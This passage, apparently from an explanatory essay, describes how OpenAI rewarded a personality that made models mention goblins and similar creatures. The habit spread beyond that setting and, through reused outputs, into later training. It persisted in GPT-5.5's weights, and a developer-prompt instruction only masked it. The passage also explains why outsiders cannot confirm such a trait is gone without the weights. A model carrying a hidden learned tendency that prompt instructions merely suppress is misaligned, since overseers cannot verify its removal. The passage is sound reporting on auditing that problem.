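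The remaining third of the mentions were in responses without that personality, so the habit had spread beyond the setting that OpenAI rewarded. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes the company's explanation that later training can reinforce such a tic, "especially if those outputs are reused in supervised fine-tuning or preference data". This resembles the experiments of Roe and colleagues, in which a model's traits passed to the next model through its text.

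OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then and showed the habit too. The tendency was in the model's weights, so the company added text to the developer prompt to discourage it.

Outsiders can run the same prompts many times on two versions of a service and measure how often a pattern appears, which is enough to tell whether users will notice a change. Without the weights, they can't remove a layer, look for a second copy or compare activations. They also may not know whether the company has changed the model, the system prompt or both. If GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins less often after the new instruction, the drop would not show that the tendency had left its weights.
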